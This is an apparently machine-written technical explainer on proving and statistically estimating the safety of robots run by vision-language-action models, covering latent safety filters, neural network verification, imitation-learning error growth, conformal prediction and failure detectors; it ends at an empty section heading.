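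**The latent state keeps every fact that matters for safety.** Suppose the latent state of the braking vehicle records its distance from the wall but not its speed, which a single image doesn't show. At 32 cm, a vehicle at rest has a margin of 32 cm, while one moving at 0.8 m/s on a dry floor has none. The filter has to treat both alike, so if speeds of up to 0.8 m/s are possible, it must stop the resting vehicle from moving closer. Mootz and colleagues showed in an earlier 2026 paper that a proof needs an extra margin for such cases, equal to the largest drop in safety between states that share a latent state.

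Their new experiment shows how easily a world model loses a crucial fact. A planner pushes a ball through a simulated maze with a block in it. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and speed. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. They compared three ways of using the safety labels and set each filter to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions:

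| Use of the safety labels | Scene pairs told apart | Accepted dangers due to the block | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifier on a finished world model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| also in the world model's training | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| separate encoder trained only on safety | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had not retained information about the block, apparently because its training objective didn't require it. Its filter accepted 15% of the dangerous actions involving the block but still met the 2% target, because that target is an average over all dangers. It also rejected many safe actions because it couldn't distinguish them from dangerous ones. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without any filter, but the ball hit a wall in 6% of runs, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters.

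A separate encoder can recover information that the world model drops, but not information that the camera never recorded. It also failed to tell 14% of the pairs apart, so the premise doesn't fully hold even in this small maze. The experiment covers one environment and one world model, so the result for a large robot foundation model could be better or worse.

**The failure labels are correct.** In the maze, the labels come from a simulator that tracks every contact and checks whether braking after the push would still prevent contact. In the Skittles experiment, people labelled an image as a failure if they could see a spill. Labelling by sight is reliable for spilled sweets but not for a cracked cup or a strained joint. *SafeDojo* learns only whether contact occurs, so it treats a light touch and a hard blow the same.

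Labels also fix the constraint in advance, so a new constraint normally requires a new safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training one value for many possible constraints. The user shows the robot an image of what it should avoid, and the filter treats all sufficiently similar latent states as failures. However, a safety proof would then require similarity in the latent space to correspond to real danger in the robot's environment.

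A safety filter relies on an accurate safety value. In the car experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, even the controller with access to the true state failed from 4 of the 250 starting states, although a safe policy existed for all of them. They could count these failures because the problem has only three variables, which let them compare the results with a solution computed on a grid. The Skittles bag experiment has no such solution, so nobody can say which states the filter wrongly rates as safe.

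## What can be proved about the trained policy itself

A safety filter makes a proof about the vision-language-action model (VLA) unnecessary. But the filter needs a safe set and an accurate estimate of the state, and both are hard to obtain for a robot with cameras. The alternative is to prove that the trained network keeps the robot within its limits without a filter. This is difficult because a VLA is far larger than the networks that existing tools can analyse. It also learned by imitation, so small errors can take the robot into situations that its training data don't contain.

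### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network's output for every input in a given set. Testing can't do this because the set is infinite. Most networks in this field use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Here is a network with two of them, which turns an input $x$ between −1 and 1 into a speed command in metres per second:

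$$u = \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x - 0.5)$$

The command $u$ follows $x$ up to 0.5 m/s and then stays there. A verifier has to find this limit. The simplest method bounds the output of each ReLU separately. The first output is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 1 on $u$. This is twice the true maximum because the method combines the largest output of the first ReLU with the smallest output of the second, and no single $x$ produces both.

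Linear bound propagation keeps track of $x$ by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. On this range, $\max(0,x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, and $\max(0,x-0.5)$ is at least $(x-0.5)/2$. Subtracting the lines cancels $x$ and leaves a bound of 0.75. This is too loose to prove that the speed stays below 0.6, so the verifier splits the input range at zero and bounds each half separately. For negative $x$, both ReLUs output zero. For positive $x$, the first is simply $x$, and a better line for the second lowers the bound to exactly 0.5. This combination of bounding and splitting, called branch and bound, is the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

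The number of splits makes this difficult. Every ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations. Good bounds rule out most of them at once, but *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as the logic puzzles from the section on decision processes, although a counterexample is easy to check.

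A small network can encode such a puzzle. Each input stands for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", one ReLU computes $\max(0,\,1 - A - B - (1 - C))$, which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it doesn't. Two more ReLUs compute $\max(0,A) - \max(0,2A-1)$, which is 0 only if $A$ is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities 0. The competition includes 100 networks built in roughly this way, half of them from puzzles with no solution, to check that the tools give correct answers.

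Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 45 networks have 300 ReLUs and five inputs each. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some didn't finish. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Verifiers still run out of time on larger networks, even those trained to be easy to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 tasks undecided on six such image classifiers. One of the six classified 84% of its small test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that slight pixel changes would not alter the answer.

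| Problem in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Input numbers that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The table lists the problems people posed, and tools may have failed on some of them. The VLA π0 has about 3.3 billion parameters, 24 times as many as VGG16. VGG16 is also an older design built from simple layers. VLAs use transformers, whose attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and this loosens the bounds. π0 is more than 40,000 times as large as the transformers in the competition, which have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

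### Pixel changes and real scenes

Even a much faster verifier would need a set of inputs that describes what the robot may see. Image benchmarks usually let every pixel vary independently by a small amount, such as one of the 255 steps between black and white. Such a set mostly contains faint noise that no camera would produce, and it leaves out ordinary events. If a white mug on a dark table moves one pixel sideways in the image, the pixels along its edge change by up to 255 steps. A set that lets every pixel vary that much contains every possible image, including those that require a different action.

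One benchmark in the competition tests small camera movements instead. It uses a dense 3D scan of indoor scenes to calculate how much each pixel can change when the camera moves slightly, and the verifier must prove that the network still recognises the object. Each proof covers a tiny movement, such as 0.01 mm in either direction. With that range, covering one metre of straight-line travel would take 50,000 proofs, even if the camera didn't turn and nothing in the room moved.

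Another option is to have a second network generate the controller's input images. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The verifier then analyses the generator and controller as one network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real image may not be among them. Two numbers might describe the variation on a taxiway fairly well, but a living room with people in it would need far more, and somebody would have to show that the generator leaves out nothing that matters.

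### Proofs about the whole control loop

A bound on the network's output for one set of images covers only a single decision, but a proof of safety has to cover the whole run. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, avoid following long runs by using a Lyapunov function. This is a function $V$ that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ at every step, the robot must approach the goal:

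$$V(\xi_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(\xi_t)$$

The vector $\xi$ contains the true state and the error in the robot's estimate of it. For a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle, these are the angle, the speed and the errors in both. The verifier takes a box of such vectors and has to show that at every point in it, either $V$ is at least some threshold $c$, or $V$ shrinks as required and the next point is still in the box. The points in the box with $V$ below $c$ then form a set that the robot never leaves, so the proof also guarantees any limits on the state that hold throughout this set.

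When the bounds on a box are too loose, α,β-CROWN cuts it into smaller ones. As with a grid, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Yang and colleagues verified neural controllers and neural state estimators for the pendulum and for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They describe these as the first formal guarantees for neural controllers that don't measure the full state. The pendulum is harder to control because its motor can supply only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal.

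These proofs assume exact knowledge of the dynamics and of how the sensors respond to the state. They allow for uncertainty about where the system starts but not for disturbances or sensor noise, so they are not robust in the sense of this question. Yang and colleagues also trained the controller, the estimator and $V$ together to satisfy the condition, using a quick search for violations during training and the verifier at the end. A developer can't apply this method to a finished policy that was never trained to have a Lyapunov function.

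Later work has improved the training more than it has increased the size of the systems. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) does the splitting during training. The competition's quadrotor problem comes from a controller made with this technique. In that problem, a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's physics replaces the equations, so a proof would apply to that network's version of the quadrotor. The competition's safety certificates are closer to the safe sets of the last section. A tool must prove, for every state in a bounded region, that the certificate's safe set respects the constraints and that the robot can't leave it. These tasks have two to six state variables and no camera.

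### Policies that use random numbers

Many VLAs generate actions from random numbers, using flow matching or a similar method, diffusion. The same image can therefore lead to different actions, so a verifier has to treat the random numbers as additional inputs. These numbers usually follow a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so a proof over a bounded set leaves out some draws. Suppose a VLA draws 70 random numbers to generate ten actions for an arm, and the proof covers draws in which every number is within four standard deviations of the mean. About 0.4% of draws fall outside that set. At two draws per second, that happens about five times in ten minutes. Covering six standard deviations makes the chance of this negligible, but the larger set makes the bounds looser.

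A developer could instead start the action generator from the same numbers every time, which makes the policy deterministic without retraining. The verifier would still have to follow the generator through every refinement step, and its bounds would loosen at each one. Randomness can help a robot that learned by imitation, as the next results show, so removing it may worsen the robot's performance.

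### How imitation errors grow

VLAs learn mainly from demonstrations, usually by people who steer the robot remotely. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. Its training error is averaged over situations the expert reached. When the robot acts on its own, it reaches slightly different situations, where its next error may be larger.

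The effect of a deviation then depends on whether the robot and the policy together amplify or shrink it. If they multiply it by 1.1 at every step, a deviation of 0.01 mm grows about 13,800-fold, to 14 cm, after 100 steps, which is two seconds at 50 Hz. If they halve it at every step, as in the one-dimensional tube example, the total deviation never exceeds 0.02 mm, even if every step adds a new error of 0.01 mm. Two policies with the same training error can therefore behave very differently, so a low training error alone does not prove that a policy is safe.

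One might expect trouble only with robots that are unstable to begin with. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove otherwise. They use a very strong definition of stability. For any two starting states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and any two sequences of control inputs, the resulting states must satisfy

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1} \rVert \le C\rho^{t}\,\lVert x_1 - x'_1 \rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t} \rho^{\,t-k}\,\lVert u_k - u'_k \rVert ,$$

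with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Two copies of the robot that receive the same commands therefore approach each other from any starting point, much as trajectories do under a contraction metric. The theorem describes a family of imitation problems under these conditions:

- The dynamics are stable in this sense, both without control and under the expert's control.
- The expert and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth, and the expert's action depends only on the current state.
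- The learner doesn't know the dynamics. It receives $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps and can't try anything on the robot or ask the expert for more.
- The learned policy also depends only on the current state. Its average action is smooth, and any randomness is the same in every state.

In this family, some learning method can always reduce the training error to the order of $\varepsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ and $s$ describe how hard the expert's behaviour is to learn. But for every method that returns policies of the kind in the last condition, at least one problem in the family has an expected extra cost during operation of at least

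$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{M L^2}\right\}.$$

$L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy's average action may be, and $C_2$ depends only on $k$ and $s$. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If $k$ equals $s$, the learner needs about 130 times as many demonstrations to make up for 100 more steps. The theorem holds however the learner uses the data, so a better training algorithm can't avoid it.

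### Why stable dynamics don't prevent it

The proof is built around two small systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. With one choice of its parameter, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{System A:}\quad & p' = 1.5\,p + 0.75\,q + u_1, & q' &= -0.75\,p + u_2 \\
\text{System B:}\quad & p' = -0.875\,p + 0.75\,q + u_1, & q' &= u_2
\end{aligned}
$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ are the next values of $p$ and $q$. Both systems settle at zero without any control. In System A, $p$ would grow by half at every step on its own, but it pushes $q$ in the opposite direction, and $q$ then pulls $p$ back.

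Near the resting point, $p$ is always zero in the demonstrations, so they show only that the expert responds to $q$ with $u_1 = -0.75\,q$, which is the same in both systems. An imitator that copies this response cancels the effect of $q$ on $p$, which is the connection that kept $p$ under control in System A.

The imitator could compensate by responding to $p$ as well, with $u_1 = a\,p$. Each step then multiplies a deviation in $p$ by $1.5 + a$ in System A and by $a - 0.875$ in System B. The deviation shrinks only if $a$ is between −2.5 and −0.5 in System A, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in System B. No value works for both, and the best compromise lets the deviation grow by 19% per step in either system. The expert's policy includes the right response to $p$, but its demonstrations never require it. The full construction adds an opening move that the imitator cannot learn exactly from any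 finite number of demonstrations, so it starts with a small error in $p$.

Sending no commands would keep both systems stable but would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of the full construction, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the robot's errors grew during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Over longer runs, random commands did better than every learned policy.

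A policy can fall outside this theorem if it has memory, makes sudden jumps, or varies its randomness with the state. For example, a policy with memory can observe how $p$ responded to its last command and infer which system it controls. Many VLAs fall outside the theorem because they commit to several actions at once or use flow matching. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that these VLAs can fail, but this is no guarantee that they will work.

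Another theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues covers dynamics that may be unstable without the expert's control. It gives a family of such problems in which the extra cost grows as $2^H$, up to a ceiling, for every method that learns from demonstrations alone, whatever kind of policy it produces. The number of steps $H$ can be at most $\tfrac12 e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables, so the result covers 100 steps only for systems with at least 43 state variables. A humanoid that has to keep its balance is unstable and has enough state variables, but a particular humanoid task may not be one of the hard cases.

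### Action chunks

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that two common practices in robot learning prevent this growth under suitable conditions. One is action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before it looks again. If the dynamics are stable and the feedback causes the instability, less frequent feedback gives deviations time to die out. Control engineers usually distrust action chunking because the robot ignores new information during those actions.

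The definition of stability shows how long a chunk has to be. Suppose the policy plans its chunk with an internal model in which the robot is also stable, and a change in the state changes its action by at most $L$ times as much. A deviation at the start of a chunk of $\ell$ actions is then multiplied by at most

$$C\rho^{\ell} + \ell\,L\,C^2\rho^{\,\ell-1}$$

by the end of it. The first term is what remains of the original deviation, and the second comes from the different actions that the policy chose because of it. With $C = L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 1.5 for single actions, so deviations may grow. It is 0.88 for chunks of three and 0.07 for chunks of eight. The internal model doesn't have to be accurate.

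Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long action chunks, the robot's total squared deviation from the expert is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task. The guarantee requires the robot to carry out the chunk, so it is lost if the robot predicts eight actions but looks again after each one. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, even though the policy had access to the full state. But on a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking was disastrous.

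Low-level controllers can provide the stability that chunking needs. If a VLA outputs a target position for the gripper and a fast motor controller moves the gripper towards it, a gripper that starts 1 cm off course ends up in almost the same place as one that starts on course. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) combines stabilising low-level controllers with added noise in the training data to obtain guarantees for generative policies such as diffusion models.

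The arm can be stable in this sense, but some of the objects it touches are not. If a mug stands 5 cm further to the left, it stays there when the arm repeats the same movements, so the two situations never converge as the definition requires. The arm itself also fails the definition if the VLA outputs displacements ("move 2 cm forward") instead of positions, because a gripper that is 1 cm off course stays 1 cm off course. The error doesn't grow exponentially in either case, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

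### Noise in the demonstrations

The other practice is to add small random noise to the expert's commands during some of the demonstrations. The robot executes the noisy command, and the recording keeps the command without the noise. In System A or B, the noise would make $p$ nonzero, and the expert's reaction would reveal the missing value of $a$. Noise works well because it enters through the same motors as the policy's own errors, so it pushes the robot in the directions where those errors would grow.

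Zhang and colleagues allow dynamics that are unstable without control, but require that the expert stabilises the robot and that the expert, the learned policy and the dynamics are smooth. If half of the demonstrations contain noise of a suitable size, the total squared deviation is at most proportional to the training error times the number of steps, so it grows at most linearly rather than exponentially. The other half must be free of noise, because a policy trained only on disturbed runs can learn a slightly wrong path. In simulated running tasks, this method performed about as well as methods in which the expert repeatedly corrects the learned policy.

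Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid exponential error growth without deliberate noise in the demonstrations. This requires the expert's states to be spread out enough already, with a smooth probability density over all state variables. Demonstrations that repeat nearly identical movements don't meet this condition.

VLA training meets only some of these assumptions:

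| Assumption | Does VLA training meet it? |
|---|---|
| The robot executes several actions before it looks again | often, though not always for long enough |
| Dynamics are stable without feedback | for an arm that receives target positions; not for loose objects or a balancing humanoid |
| The policy's internal model is stable | unknown, as nobody has checked it for a VLA |
| Some demonstrations contain noise, with the correct command recorded | not by default; operators make mistakes, but the recording keeps the mistaken command |
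| Smooth dynamics (for the result on noise) | not when the gripper makes or breaks contact |
| The expert's action depends only on the current state | doubtful, as operators differ in strategy and remember what they have seen |
| The policy can read the state | no, it receives images |

VLAs may still work when these assumptions don't hold. Operators' corrections probably give some of the benefit of deliberately added noise, and Zhang and colleagues expect some of their results to extend to piecewise smooth dynamics. But without the assumptions, the theorems only explain why some training practices work and don't provide a guarantee for a particular robot.

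Even if every assumption held, the theorems would limit only an average over runs. If the expected total squared deviation were 1 cm², for example, the probability of straying 10 cm or more from the expert's path at any point in a run would be at most 1%. To calculate such a figure, a developer would need numerical values for the constants in the theorem and a reliable estimate of the training error. The guarantee would also cover only deviation from the expert's behavior, so the robot would copy any risk the expert took.

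### What can be proved about an unmodified VLA

The guaranteed properties come from the components at the network's output. A VLA that chooses each action from a fixed list of values can't command anything outside the list. If the robot's software caps speed commands at 0.5 m/s, no image or instruction can produce a faster command. These worst-case guarantees on the control input can be proved without analyzing the network. They do little to limit where the robot goes, and it can still hit someone at a permitted speed.

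Bound propagation can in principle handle all the operations in a VLA, so a developer could compute limits on its actions for small pixel changes around one recorded image. For a model this large, the limits would probably be too wide to exclude any action the robot can take. Even tight limits would cover only small variations of that one image, so they wouldn't apply to the next image from the robot's camera.

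A worst-case proof that a VLA keeps a robot's state within a limit would need tight bounds for a network with billions of parameters, a set that contains every image the robot may see, and a model of how the robot's actions change those images. The closed-loop proofs by Yang and colleagues used small networks, simple sensors and exact dynamics, and they still required training the controller for the proof. No current method can prove that a robot run by a VLA will stay 30 cm away from a person while carrying tea, even in a single room where the furniture never moves.

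## Statistical guarantees and changed conditions

Without a worst-case proof for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a developer can still run the robot many times, count its failures, and use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit applies to later runs only if they resemble the test runs.

### What clean trials establish

As the first section showed, 300 clean runs put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For any number $n$ of independent clean runs, the limit is the rate $p$ at which $(1-p)^n$, the probability of completing them all without a failure, equals 5%:

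$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large.

| Clean runs | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Testing time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 3 million | one in a million | 5.7 years |

Leeman and colleagues' three clean TurtleBot runs therefore rule out only failure rates above 63%. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million clean runs, or 4.7 million runs if one fails. A hundred robots working day and night could complete three million one-minute runs in three weeks. A household product may well need such a low rate, because even at that rate a million robots making 20 trips a day each would fail 20 times a day in total. Simulated runs are cheaper, but they bound only the simulated robot's failure rate.

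The count also restarts whenever the developer retrains the network. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that even a different control rate or a longer history of observations changes the system under test, and that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Suppose the developer runs the robot 30 times in each of ten homes, and the only hazard is a kind of glass table that the camera can't see. If a home has such a table, the robot fails there every time. If all 300 runs succeed, they amount to only ten independent trials, so up to 26% of homes could still have such a table.

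The developer must also fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who starts again after each failure will eventually see 300 successful runs in a row from almost any robot. A robot that fails in 2% of runs will need about 21,000 runs on average to produce such a streak, which is easy in simulation.

### Comparing two policies

Developers more often ask whether a new policy is better than the old one, and they usually have few trials to decide it. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) runs ten trials per method and task and reports the resulting uncertainty. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and eight successes with a rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, one policy succeeds at a pancake task in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. If all success rates were equally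 likely before the trials, the second policy still has an 11% chance of being better.

Running both policies from the same starting positions can make the comparison more efficient. McNemar's test uses only the pairs of trials in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. If the new policy alone succeeds in ten pairs and the old one alone succeeds in two, equally good policies would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one only 1.9% of the time.

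Sequential tests let the evaluator look at the results after every trial and stop once the difference between two policies is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test that keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better below a chosen limit. According to *Physical AI*, a sequential test with 10 to 50 trials can reduce the number of trials by up to 32% at the same reliability. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to measures other than success and failure. For safety, such a measure could be the robot's smallest distance to a person in each run, which would record near misses as well as collisions.

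### Conformal prediction

Counting failures gives a single failure rate for the whole robot, but a planner that computes tubes needs a bound on the error at each step. Conformal prediction provides this bound from recorded data.

Suppose an engineer has recorded 19 errors of a camera's distance estimate, and the robot is about to make a 20th. If the 20 errors could have occurred in any order with equal probability, the new one is the largest with a probability of 1 in 20. The largest recorded error is therefore a valid bound on the new one with 95% probability. The argument needs no knowledge of the neural network and no assumption that the errors follow a bell curve. With $n$ recorded errors and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$, the engineer sorts the errors and takes the one with rank

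$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

For 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there are too few data for any finite bound.

Exchangeability is the assumption that every order of the errors is equally likely. Independent errors under unchanging conditions satisfy it, but errors from a lens that slowly gets dirty do not, because the later ones tend to be larger.

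A plan with 30 steps needs a bound that holds at all 30. Nath and colleagues use the union bound, dividing the permitted failure probability equally among the steps. If the whole plan is allowed a 5% chance of failure, each step gets $0.05/30$, or about 0.17%. The probability that a new error is larger than every recorded error must then be at most 1 in 600, which requires at least 599 calibration samples. With exactly 599, the bound equals the largest recorded error, so one blurred image can widen the tube at every step.

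Using whole runs as the unit can be more efficient. The engineer records 19 runs of 30 steps each, 570 images in total, and notes the largest error in each run. The largest of these 19 errors bounds every error in a new run with 95% probability. Images from the same run can resemble each other, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

### What the 95% averages over

The probability in a conformal guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets. The set the engineer actually collects may have unusually small errors, which make the bound too low. With 599 samples, 5% of calibration sets give a bound that new errors exceed in more than 0.5% of steps, three times the permitted rate. The union bound over 30 steps then allows a failure in 15% of plans. To be 95% confident that the bound from one set meets the 0.17% target, the engineer needs 1,796 samples. The calculation is the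 same as for clean runs, with an error above the bound counting as a failure.

The guarantee also averages over situations. Suppose 19 out of 20 trips go through a bright kitchen and the other goes through a dim corridor. A bound that always holds in the kitchen and never in the corridor has the correct average coverage of 95%, but it doesn't protect someone who lives at the end of the corridor.

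### Conformalised system level synthesis

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) combine conformal prediction with system level synthesis (SLS), which optimises a plan and its tube together. They consider a robot that measures its full state but has learned its dynamics from data. One network predicts the next state, and another predicts an ellipsoid that describes the likely size and direction of the first network's error. Calibration data determine how much to enlarge the ellipsoid, and SLS uses the enlarged ellipsoid as its bound on the disturbance. The planner can therefore favour routes where the model is accurate.

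The robot may have to leave the region its data cover, so nearby calibration points count for more. A point at distance $d$ from the planned state and input has weight $\rho^d$, with $\rho$ at most 1. At each step, the probability that the error stays inside the ellipsoid is at least

$$1 - \alpha_k - 2\sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S_i, S_k) - \gamma_k .$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ are the weights, scaled so that they and the weight of the new point add up to 1. $S_i$ and $S_k$ are the distributions of the errors, scaled by the predicted ellipsoid, at calibration point $i$ and at the planned state. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The last term, $\gamma_k$, grows with the width of the tube.

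To calculate the sum, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ grows at most in proportion to distance, with constant $\epsilon$. This assumption is plausible for gradual changes in friction but not for the edge of an icy patch. Data collected on only one side of the edge don't show that the edge exists.

Weighting also increases the amount of data needed. In the experiments, each plan has 15 steps and a total failure allowance of 10%, or 0.67% per step. The new point has a weight of 1 and an unknown error, so the other weights must add up to at least 149, or the ellipsoid becomes infinitely large. With $\rho = 0.5$, for example, a point three units away has a weight of one eighth, so the engineer would need 1,192 such points.

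All the tests were simulations. In the hardest test of a car with four state variables, the training data came from two separate strips of floor. The car had to cross the gap between them, where friction changed and an unmodelled force turned it towards an obstacle. The new method succeeded in all ten runs, while ordinary model predictive control (MPC) failed in two. This is weak evidence, because if the methods were equally good and two of the 20 runs failed, both failures would be ordinary MPC's 24% of the time. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, the new method succeeded in eight of ten runs and ordinary MPC in four. One of the new method's two failures was a numerical problem without a collision.

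In another test, the car started outside its training region. The first prediction errors fell outside the ellipsoids, so the bound was wrong at the start. Later errors fell inside as the controller added new measurements to the calibration set. This happened sooner when the initial set was smaller, because the new measurements then carried more weight.

The guarantee also weakens each time the controller replans, because each new plan adds a chance of error. At 0.67% per step, the probability of success guaranteed by the union bound falls to zero after 150 steps, even under unchanged conditions. The car's controller took 127 milliseconds per solution, so 150 steps could pass in 19 seconds. The true failure probability may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't prove that. The software also leaves out the linearisation error.

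### Failure detectors for VLAs

A conformal threshold can also trigger an alarm when a VLA seems about to fail. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that a VLA's internal features look alike in failed runs even when the tasks differ. They trained a small network to turn these features into a failure score, which it does at every step in less than a millisecond. They then used scores from successful runs to calculate a threshold that varies over time. The score of a new successful run stays below this threshold from start to finish with a chosen probability.

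This limits false alarms, but says nothing about missed failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

Gu and colleagues measured the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, which would be 50% by guessing. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, SAFE averaged 78%, and the best competing method averaged 74%. They also collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real arm. The calibration runs came from familiar tasks, so the guarantee doesn't formally apply to new ones.

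SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even those when the robot is still doing well. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) label individual moments instead. They first train the detector on signs of trouble that can be identified automatically, such as frozen movements or successive action sequences that don't match. People then label only the runs where the detector is least certain. The threshold still comes from successful runs alone, so this method doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures either.

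Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a failure detector, VLA-TuG, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. The detector needs a threshold that limits false alarms and catches a chosen share of failures before they occur. A statistical test checks candidate thresholds against both targets and keeps those that pass with high confidence. The test requires recorded failures. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a threshold catches at least 90% of failures in time, a developer needs at least 29 failed runs, with every failure caught in time.

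Both targets held in every experimental repetition that produced a certified threshold, compared with 57–71% for other detectors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of these repetitions, compared with 0–21% for the others. The paper's abstract reports the 86% figure for both targets together, but its introduction reports it for false alarms alone. This difference matters because missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms.

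Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE in scenes with added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions, and improved it by including such changes in the training and calibration data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real arm run by π0, the F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over several thresholds. But more than half of these runs failed, so a detector that always predicts failure would score 0.73. With another VLA, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore exchangeability under arbitrary changes.

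These detectors also usually predict whether the robot will fail to complete its task, for instance by missing a grasp, whereas robust constrained control requires predicting constraint violations. A robot that delivers the tea but brushes against a child on the way would count as a success. A developer could relabel the runs by constraint violations, but would need many recorded violations. The alarm must also come early enough for the robot to stop.

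### How conditions change

Kojima and colleagues expect robots with foundation models to move from fenced factory areas into homes, restaurants and public squares. With each move, the robot's conditions differ from those in which the developer collected the data, a problem known as distribution shift.

The controller itself causes some of the shift, and not only through growing imitation errors. Suppose an engineer measures perception errors while an old controller drives the robot down the middle of a room. The resulting bound is small, so the new planner allows the robot to pass close to furniture, where the errors are larger. Measuring again with the new planner produces a different bound, which changes the route again.

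*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses this problem by collecting new trajectories with the latest policy in every round of training. The engineer could also freeze the finished controller and test it in complete runs, so that the clean-run calculation already includes the states the controller brings about. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) starts from a simpler setting in which the robot's control input doesn't affect its surroundings, so recorded pedestrian movements remain representative whatever the robot does. That assumption doesn't hold in a living room, where people step aside for a robot or reach for the mug it carries.

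Even a frozen controller makes different errors when the robot moves to a new home, because wallpaper, lamps and mirrors change the images. Testing in a random sample of homes gives a limit on the failure rate that holds on average over similar homes. However, an average failure rate of 1% could mean that the robot fails on every run in one home out of a hundred. That home would need its own calibration, in which somebody measures the true distances for hundreds of images.

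Tasks are even harder to sample, because users choose them. Someone whose robot carries mugs reliably may next ask it to carry a pan of hot oil. According to Gu and colleagues, VLAs succeed in up to 80–90% of runs on familiar tasks but only 30–60% on unfamiliar ones. A user may also repeat an instruction because it makes the robot misbehave, in which case the average success rate on ordinary instructions is irrelevant.

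### What the corrections need to know

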